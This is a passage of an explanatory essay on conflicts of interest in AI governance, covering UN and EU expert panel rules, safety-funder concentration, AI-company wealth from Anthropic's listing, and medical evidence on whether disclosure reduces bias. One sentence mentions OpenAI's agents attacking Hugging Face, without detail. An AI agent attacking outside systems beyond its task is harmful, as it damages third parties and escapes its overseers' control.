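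Disagreement about the brief doesn't prove that money influenced it. Bengio warned about loss of control before LawZero existed, and his donors presumably supported him because of those warnings. Published declarations wouldn't settle whether money influenced the brief, but they would have left reporters much less to reveal.

### The stricter EU rule

The European Union has its own scientific panel, which advises the officials who enforce the AI Act and can alert them to dangerous models. The panel's 60 members were announced on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN's on almost every point.

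| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| What members declare | Financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality | Any interest that may compromise independence or reasonably seem to, including those of close family |
| Updates | Ongoing | Whenever circumstances change |
| Publication of declarations | Not required | Required by law |
| Employees of AI companies | Allowed | Barred during their term |

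The publication rule comes from *Article 68* of the EU AI Act, which also requires the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, to actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest. The European Commission (2025) added the point about close family in its call for applicants. That addition would include a case like Karnofsky's, which a form limited to the expert's own shares and jobs would not cover.

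The European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars members of the EU panel from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN panel's members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft could not join the EU panel without leaving their jobs. But because the bar covers only the term, it doesn't on its own stop someone from joining the panel soon after leaving a company, or taking a job at one soon after their term ends. The phrase "could affect" also leaves some room for contracts that officials consider harmless.

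The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, wanted the Commission to go further. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that officials can't manage conflicts of interest and must eliminate them. Besides making a moral argument, it warns that AI companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel wasn't impartial, as a drug company had done successfully that March. One member's ties to a single company could therefore help any company that wanted to overturn a decision.

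Eliminating every conflict would be difficult if past funding counted, because Abdalla and Abdalla found that company ties were common among computer scientists. The council suggested moving experts with conflicts to a separate advisory forum if the Commission couldn't find enough experts without conflicts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a similar compromise. It would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. That would have preserved most of the expertise while keeping company employees away from the final text.

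### Bengio's other seats and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, and he chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned to review the evidence on AI risks. As chair, he had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. His last documented term ended in March 2026. Kahl uses the report as an example of how separate institutions can each check one role while no one checks how the roles fit together.

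In April 2025, the government said it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. There was a practical reason to choose Mila, since the report needed researchers who answered to its chair and Mila could employ them. British law required the government to assess conflicts of interest before it awarded the contract, and it did. When a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

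Bengio also joined the expert advisory board of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which then gave LawZero a grant of up to £697,756 for research that he leads. The money goes to LawZero and covers staff costs and overheads. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious problem. But advisers guide the program's research focus, so they can make a later application from their own institute more likely to fit. The government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so this could have happened only if it had consulted the advisers beforehand.

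The government was asked in the Lords which interests the advisers had declared and what recusal rules had applied. It gave the amount of LawZero's grant and described the board's role, but did not answer either question. Kahl notes that there may still have been declarations and recusals, and he makes no allegation against Bengio. The government may have handled everything properly, and could have shown this in a few lines by listing what Bengio declared and which discussions, if any, he left.

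## Does a wider range of funders bring independence?

An organization can't sell its donors' shares in an AI company the way an expert can sell their own. Several of the largest donors to AI governance work have invested in AI companies, and many employees of such companies may soon become donors too. An organization that depends too much on one donor usually looks for others. This protects it if it falls out with the first donor, but helps much less if the new donors' money depends on the same company.

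### The alternatives to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has urged other funders to enter the field and concedes that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It gives no percentage, but Manifund estimates the share at roughly 70% in 2025 and a little over half in 2026. The table lists the main alternatives. Its figures for Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation are also Manifund's and cover AI safety only.

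| Source | Amount | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m in 2025, $200m expected in 2026 | Donors it advises, partly through pooled funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m in 2025, $64m expected in 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz |
| Humanity AI | $500m over five years, announced in October 2025 | Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard |
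| UK Alignment Project | More than £27m | The British government and other backers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025, $250m expected in 2026 | Its stake in OpenAI |

Among Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share falls from 80% in 2025 to 65% in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, it falls only from 80% to 78%. The field is becoming less dependent on one foundation largely because a foundation tied to a frontier AI company has started giving.

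The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also less separate from Moskovitz's funding than it used to be, because he now supplies nearly half the money in its main round.

Humanity AI is more clearly independent of Coefficient, since most of its members' money comes from older fortunes. But it averages only $100 million a year, which it spreads across democracy, education, culture, work and security. A think tank that studies AI and jobs has a better chance of a grant from it than an evaluator that tests models for dangerous abilities.

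Coefficient has also recruited outside donors, who supplied about a fifth of its giving in 2025. This probably did little to diversify AI funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. These donors also rely on the same Coefficient staff to choose the grants.

Small donors are attractive because they are the hardest to please or offend as a group. But at the imaginary institute with the $10 million budget, 45,000 people would each have to give $100 a year to replace donor A's $4.5 million.

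### METR's funders

METR has one of the most varied lists of funders in the field, and Coefficient Giving isn't on it. METR thanks seven foundations, including Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and four individuals by name, including Dylan Field, co-founder of the design software company Figma. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute, Jane Street staff, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the pooled funds of Longview and Effektiv Spenden, and the Audacious Project.

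If one of these donors stopped funding METR in anger, METR would probably survive, although the Audacious Project's $17 million might still be a large part of METR's funding.

The list looks less varied when judged by who owns AI shares. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors. They are behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, respectively. Jane Street itself later invested in Anthropic. Some of these investors may have since sold their shares, and METR's rule on gifts doesn't cover investors anyway.

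Government money avoids this problem but brings others. METR has a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces rules on the companies METR evaluates. Governments can also cancel programs after an election. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues that philanthropy has to pay for evaluators until governments are ready to regulate. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Berger has an interest in this argument, but small public institutes do compete for staff with companies that can offer shares.

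### Where Moskovitz's Anthropic shares went

Public evidence doesn't establish that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, owns Anthropic shares, though critics often assume it does. According to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders don't know who decides when to sell the shares or what the proceeds will pay for.

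ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, before the transfer. The following year's tax return, due no later than May 2026, should show whether Good Ventures received the shares, because a private foundation must attach a schedule of its investments. If the shares went to another kind of nonprofit, its return might not itemize them.

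If Good Ventures, the field's largest funder, holds several billion dollars of Anthropic shares on top of its other assets, a crash in the share price would noticeably reduce what it can give. But if a separate nonprofit holds the shares and spends the money on malaria, AI governance organizations have little reason to care about the price.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers staff but not donors, so it doesn't address this point. Its rules for staff are fairly strict. Anyone who investigates grants must list relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then require disclosure to other approvers, independent review, or recusal. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary doesn't list the companies or specify whether staff may keep shares they already own. A grant officer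 would have to declare $20,000 of Anthropic stock, but readers know only that the funder's main donors put a stake worth billions into an unnamed nonprofit.

### The $40 billion forecast

In September 2026, Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. He was using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10% of that each year, they give $37 billion. Berger compared the annual amount to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it is less than 10% of all American giving.

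Anthropic has gone public, but OpenAI has not. Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Less than two weeks after the interview appeared, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

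Anthropic's part of the forecast already looks large. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the company at $1.5 trillion at its debut. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The pledge and the fund together come to about half of Ransohoff's $370 billion, before any gifts from other employees.

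Little of this has reached nonprofits yet. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Promises can also take decades to fulfil. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

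Most of the money will probably go to other causes. But if AI safety and governance got 1% of $40 billion a year, that would be $400 million, about what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

The value of these promises changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and traded around $95 by mid-afternoon. At those prices, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, then $150 billion, then $128 billion. The $22 billion fall within hours was more than 50 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

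### Gifts from company staff

Anthropic's employees are more likely than most rich people to give to AI safety, because many of them share social circles with people who work on it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, has written that they could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. That policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A grant from an employee probably doesn't count as a financial interest, but a reviewer who relies on many such grants has a similar reason to hope that Anthropic's shares do well.

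Employees of AI developers may soon have much more to give to AI safety groups than the companies do. METR refuses gifts from these employees, and the Tarbell Center says it doesn't currently accept them. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on such gifts. FAR.AI has a 10% cap on money from developers, but the cap apparently doesn't cover gifts from their employees.

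Employees don't necessarily want what their employer wants. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported state AI safety laws, and to groups backing him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Bores. This is good evidence that staff can hold company shares and still fund a candidate their boss opposes. At Anthropic, staff and executives backed the same side, so their donations can't show whether they would fund a critic of the company.

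Transformer expects groups that want to stop or sharply slow AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, to get little of the Anthropic money, while evaluators and alignment researchers do well. Those who predict this don't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Someone who thought Anthropic should shut down would probably not work there, and people rarely fund campaigns they think are wrong. But if most new donors think these campaigns are wrong, a wider range of donors could still reduce the variety of opinions that get funded.

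### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the most direct case of a funder whose money depends on one AI company. In January 2026, it had about $130 billion in assets, mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the foundation shared all but one of its board members with the company. Despite its name, the foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year.

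The foundation will have more to give as OpenAI succeeds, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, presents this tie as an advantage. But the board's members would also have to decide whether to fund research that could hurt OpenAI, and they have duties to the company as well as the charity.

California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Officials required the insurers to preserve their charitable assets, which led to new foundations with boards separate from the companies. Critics of OpenAI's structure say that Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls drug companies and still has a fully independent board. A foundation can therefore keep a large stake in a company without letting the company's directors choose its grantees.

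The foundation's early grants look better than its structure. In December 2025, it announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits. One recipient, the community organizing network PICO California, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more independent and accountable. PICO got $450,000 with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and it planned to stay active in the coalition.

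The foundation's funding of a critic, PICO, is encouraging, but the grants were tiny compared with its assets, and PICO's main demand was that the foundation give away more money. A large, repeated grant to an organization that wants regulators to restrict OpenAI's products would be a better test.

### Two donors and one share price

Diversification can fail when donors' wealth comes from the same source. The imaginary institute gets 45% of its budget from donor A and 25% from donor B, and its effective number of donors is about 3.6. Suppose A and B both depend on shares in the same AI company. If the share price falls, both will have less to give, so for this purpose they are one donor providing 70% of the budget. The effective number of donors then falls to 2.0, as it would if both passed on the same family's money.

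In practice, the two donors' giving won't move in perfect lockstep, because A may have other investments and B may plan years ahead. A correlation, written ρ, can express how closely the two move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). If all donors' gifts are equally volatile and the small donors' gifts move independently, the formula is:

effective donors = 1 ÷ (0.274 + 2 × ρ × 0.45 × 0.25)

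The 0.274 is the institute's original sum of squared shares, so when ρ is 0, the result is still 3.6. It falls to 2.6 when ρ is 0.5 and to 2.0 when ρ is 1. Even a moderate link between A and B therefore removes most of the benefit of having both.

Recruiting more donors may not help. Suppose the institute limits A and B to 20% each and replaces the lost money with ten new donors who give $300,000 each.

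| The institute's donors | Effective number, counting names | Effective number, counting sources of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Original donors | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Ten new donors with unrelated wealth | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Ten new donors who own the same shares as A and B | 10.2 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the institute has met a strict 20% cap and nearly doubled its number of donors, but 70% of its budget still depends on one company's share price. A group that recruits ten Anthropic employees as donors to reduce its reliance on an Anthropic investor could end up in this position.

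If the shares halved in value and A and B halved their gifts, the institute would lose $3.5 million a year. Its reserves would cover the gap for about 17 months. If it cut spending immediately instead, it would lose 14 of its 40 staff. It would also be looking for new donors alongside every other organization with the same problem. Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and nonprofits lost grants that its founder's charity had promised. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so a fraud on that scale is unlikely. A price crash would stop new gifts, but nobody would claw back those already made.

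Counting funders by source of wealth overstates other dangers. A and B can still disagree about whether a report was unfair, and one might keep giving after the other stops. For a dispute over findings, 3.6 is more accurate, unless A and B take advice from the same people. Transformer makes this point in arguing that Coefficient's call for new funders will do little if Anthropic's employees let Coefficient choose their grants.

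Donors can fix the financial link more easily than organizations can. They can sell their shares and invest in a broad fund, or pay several years of a grant in advance. Eyes on OpenAI wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify for this reason. But people who expect the price to rise are reluctant to sell. In early 2026, buyers were reportedly struggling to find Anthropic employees who would sell.

### Do safety groups profit from the companies they scrutinize?

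*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) makes the broadest version of the charge, that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Its example is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help analyze its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The charge holds only if money from AI shares reaches the group and either the donor's conditions or the group's own finances then give it a reason to be lenient.

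Coefficient's grant clearly reached Redwood, but the money probably didn't come from AI shares, because Coefficient made the grant a year before Anthropic's listing and Good Ventures had billions of dollars in other assets. The link between grants and AI wealth is likely to get stronger from 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares freely. It is already there for groups funded by the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth exists because of OpenAI.

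There is no public sign that any of these donors asks for favorable findings, and PICO's grant suggests that the OpenAI Foundation didn't. A more serious worry is how donors choose which groups to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have refused because it doubted that protests work, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone. Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's largest donors, which counts somewhat against Elmore's explanation, although MIRI was mainly a research group for most of that time.

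For ordinary findings, the gain from leniency is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose A and B own only shares in one AI company and give away a fixed percentage of their wealth each year. If the institute's critical report cut the share price by 2%, their gifts would fall by $140,000, or 1.4% of its budget. At Anthropic's size, a 2% fall would erase $30 billion of market value, and very few think tank reports could cause that. The institute has far more reason to worry that A will take offense and withdraw $4.5 million.

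The institute has more to lose if it recommends something drastic. A law that halted the training of more capable models might cut the value of the shares by 80%, and the institute would lose $5.6 million a year, more than half its budget. The conflict of interest, which is small when the institute tests one model, is therefore large when it considers whether companies should be building such models at all. An organization could publish harsh evaluations for years without anyone noticing that it never considers whether the models should be built.

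The direction of the bias also depends on whose shares the donor owns. Redwood was investigating OpenAI, while Moskovitz's former stake was in OpenAI's main rival. If that gave Redwood any financial incentive, it was to be harsh toward OpenAI. Safety groups can also gain from alarming findings, which make their work seem more urgent to donors.

The people accused have some good replies. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz went further than most critics of the industry, telling the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He said this on the day of the listing, when a nonprofit he and Tuna had chosen stood to gain billions from it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. That split would be hard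 to explain if the money had bought the movement's loyalty.

These replies show that some donors and groups are willing to criticize a company despite financial ties to it, but they don't cover people who have yet to receive any money. Most of Anthropic's new donors have made no large gifts, so nobody knows how they will react when a grantee criticizes the company.

A surplus of money could make organizations more independent for a while. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cites Ransohoff's estimate that the new capital could support 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, and expects it to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. When many donors compete for a few good evaluators, an evaluator can refuse the awkward ones without losing much. Refusing becomes harder once the evaluator has relied on their gifts to hire, say, 40 more people.

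## Does disclosure reduce bias?

An organization that can't find better donors can still disclose the ones it has. Whether disclosure reduces bias depends on how readers use the information and how authors behave when they know they will have to disclose. Most of the research on both comes from medicine or laboratory games. Medicine also has good measurements of how much bias there may be to correct.

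### Company money in drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, although the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

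If sponsorship caused the whole difference behind the ratio of 1.27, about one in five favorable results from sponsored studies would have been unfavorable under another funder. The other four would have been favorable anyway, so a reader who ignores every sponsored study discards a lot of good evidence.

The usual quality checks, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out, don't suggest that sloppy research explains the bias in sponsored drug studies. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means hiding who gets which treatment. But a trial can pass every check and still compare the sponsor's drug with a weak rival, and the checks can't detect a second trial that the sponsor never published. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results. *Industry funding biases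 drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that the reviewers list this kind of "spin" among the ways a sponsor can influence a study.

Some of the gap could have a cause other than bias, because companies may pay to test drugs that really are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs, against the same rivals, under different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

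Most of this effect came from selective publication. Sponsored trials had similar patients and designs to other trials, but they were less likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did badly. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. A disclosure statement could not have solved this problem, because the missing evidence was in unpublished trials.

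Researchers still disagree about how much commercial funding biases results. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall link between commercial funding and larger treatment effects. But trials with a high risk of direct influence by the funder exaggerated effects by 12% on average. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

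In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that no one has identified a clear mechanism for funding bias and that industry influence shouldn't count as a distinct form of bias. Unpublished trials look like a fairly clear mechanism, although the result could reasonably be called publication bias instead. Either way, given the 12% figure, readers probably need to know what a funder was able to do, as well as its name. FAccT asked authors for this information on its 2023 form, and a line thanking the funder doesn't include it.

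### When a warning makes the advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not. Participants who were told about the incentive discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

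Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, offers several explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Disclosure can also ease the adviser's conscience, because the listener has been warned.

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an older study that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The sum strongly influenced their guesses, even though it obviously had nothing to do with Attila. A forecast that AI will automate most office work by 2031 could influence a reader's own estimate in the same way, even if the reader knows who paid for the forecast.

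Cain also argues that people think of bias as deliberate lying, when it is more often unintentional, so they may not discount advice from someone who seems sincere. Disclosure can even increase trust. A patient who learns that a drug's manufacturer funds the doctor's research may conclude that the doctor is honest and knows the drug well.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) replicated the backfire with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. Each adviser saw a large grid and knew it had 409 filled dots. The adviser's partner saw only a small part of the grid and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within 10. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

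Advisers who did not have to disclose this arrangement overstated the number of dots by 29 on average, and those who had to disclose it overstated the number by 92. Partners who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but as a group they did not discount it at all. Their guesses were 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 for partners who didn't know.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or because disclosing the conflict makes them feel licensed to. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar game with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary if advisers compete for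 clients. Competition is less reassuring for paid AI evaluators, because their clients are the companies they test, not the readers who rely on the results.

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply elsewhere, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The dot game result, in which disclosure backfired, may not generalize either, because the advisers knew the right answer and misled a stranger for a few dollars. A researcher who forecasts job losses doesn't know the right answer and will usually believe the forecast. Disclosure may not tempt such a researcher to exaggerate, but any bias will be harder for readers to spot.

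### Readers who think they can adjust

Doctors seem to discount company-funded research when an experiment draws attention to the funding. In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 internists judge summaries of invented trials that varied in quality and in the funding they disclosed. The doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials with money from the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency.

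The doctors marked down large, well-designed trials too. Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sided with the doctors. Cochrane's later evidence partly supports the doctors' skepticism, since sponsored studies can pass the usual checks and still favor the sponsor. But the doctors knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosure, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give.

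A more realistic test had weaker results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a randomized experiment in which general practitioners read abstracts of real trials. Some abstracts named the funder, some also listed the authors' financial conflicts, and some did neither. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions did not differ significantly among the three groups. Doctors who saw both disclosures rated the treatment's benefit 0.8 points lower than those who saw neither. This difference was just short of statistical significance, so a modest effect is still possible.

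In the most realistic experiment, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, to see or not see authors' disclosures. The trial ran for more than three years and involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. For papers with a disclosed conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect any change that editors would have considered important.

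Reviewers may have been right to leave their scores largely unchanged. A conflict should lower a paper's score only if it made the paper worse, and the experiment did not establish how often that happened. The journal also defined conflicts broadly, so only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported money from a company. Scores for those 115 barely changed either, although the sample was too small to be sure.

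The reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for conflicts once they knew about them, but their scores show no sign that they did. Nobody had told them how to do this. They could have recommended rejection, looked harder at the methods or asked for another expert, and there is no consensus on which is right. A legislator's aide reading a four-page policy brief has even less information, because the brief may not explain its methods.

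### A duty to disclose can change what people accept

In the dot game, where disclosure backfired, the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein then ran two more experiments in which new advisers could choose how to be paid. They could earn $5 if their partner guessed correctly, or accept a conflict and earn $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 too high.

| Experiment and rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average overstatement | Partners who guessed within 10 dots |
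|---|---|---|---|
| 101 pairs, no disclosure | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
| 101 pairs, mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |
| 248 pairs, no disclosure | 39% | 57 dots | 30% |
| 248 pairs, mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 dots | 51% |
| 248 pairs, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 dots | 52% |

Disclosure improved the advice mainly because it led more advisers to decline the conflict of interest. In the larger experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose it.

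Most of the advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons, and in the smaller experiment they earned less than those who accepted it. The sums were only a few dollars, so looking honest took little sacrifice, whereas a think tank that refuses its largest donor might have to lay off half its staff.

Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as mandatory disclosure, but under unusually favorable conditions. Partners received a notice if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, and the advisers knew this. People who read a think tank report get no such notice and may not realize that a funding statement is missing. Sah and Loewenstein point to the film industry, where movies that studios don't screen for critics earn more than movies with bad reviews, because some moviegoers don't realize why there are no reviews.

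Sah and Loewenstein also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. After Washington, DC, required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, their spending there, including gifts to doctors, trended down between 2007 and 2010. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors were accepting less or companies were offering less, and a trend in one city could have other causes.

Disclosure can reduce bias even when it fails to correct readers' judgment. Readers have to estimate how much the money changed the findings, and in which direction, usually with no way to check. An author deciding whether to take the money only has to imagine how the disclosure will look in print. John and colleagues suggest that disclosure may work this way at journals, where researchers might avoid a conflict or tone down their recommendations because they will have to disclose the conflict.

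### Can anyone measure the effect in AI governance?

Researchers can compare drug trials because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most reports declare their funding and trials in the same area often have similar designs. The papers in Cochrane's 2017 review covered more than 8,000 trials. AI governance has few studies that can be compared this way. If a company-funded think tank opposes licensing for AI models and a foundation-funded one supports it, no common measure shows whether funding influenced either position.

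Medical opinion is a closer parallel than medical trials. A 2020 Cochrane review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, analyzed 21 studies of those documents, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Opinion pieces by authors with financial conflicts were 2.62 times as likely to recommend the product, but the margin of error included no effect (0.91 to 7.55). For all four kinds of document combined, the ratio was 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). The reviewers had not planned this combined analysis, and 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to laboratory data.

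One study in the review looked at professional rather than financial interests. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, though the study covered only 12 guidelines and the result was uncertain. People who have built their careers on catastrophic AI risk, or on harms that AI already causes, could have a similar bias, which a funding statement wouldn't reveal.

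Abdalla and Abdalla counted AI researchers' ties to companies, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports who cites company-funded papers. Neither result shows whether the money changed the conclusions. A more direct test would give the same question and evidence to several teams with different funders, then have people who don't know who funded each team score the answers. When two evaluators test the same model for the same ability, outsiders could compare their findings much as Oostrom compared drug trials. Forecasts with dates are easier to check than policy recommendations, but some will take years to resolve.

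The most useful warning from medicine may be about unpublished work. Companies could leave METR's 2026 pilot without public notice, and Transluce can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models. A reader could know who funded both projects and still not know what was left unpublished. OpenAI's list of 14 policy grants is better in this respect because anyone can check in 2027 which projects have published nothing.

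### Where disclosure could deter

Disclosure deters people only if they would be embarrassed by what they have to disclose. In AI governance, company money is controversial enough that several organizations refuse it and advertise the refusal. Grants from Coefficient Giving are much more ordinary because the foundation funds so much of the field, and some readers may even see them as a mark of quality. A disclosure requirement will therefore probably discourage organizations from taking company money more than from depending on one foundation.

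Before they accept funding, organizations also need to know that they will have to disclose it. Advisers in the dot game knew when they chose their pay that their partners would find out about it. Epoch AI's commitment to disclose industry sponsorship came too late to affect its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI.

People may also restructure a deal to avoid disclosing it. Cain warns that advisers may avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Epoch's funding page may leave out engagements under $30,000, so a client could in principle avoid being listed by splitting a $50,000 project in two. Applying the threshold to each client's total payments over a year would close that gap.

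Deterrence doesn't help with conflicts that an organization can't avoid. METR refuses companies' money but still depends on their cooperation and has social ties to their staff. It discloses these ties, and there is no sign that disclosure has made its reports more lenient. But the experiments give little reason to think that readers will adjust for the ties correctly. For papers with serious conflicts, John and colleagues suggest that editors bring in an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods. Similarly, an evaluator could ask someone without ties to the company to check, before publication, whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The company would have to agree to let that person see the evidence.

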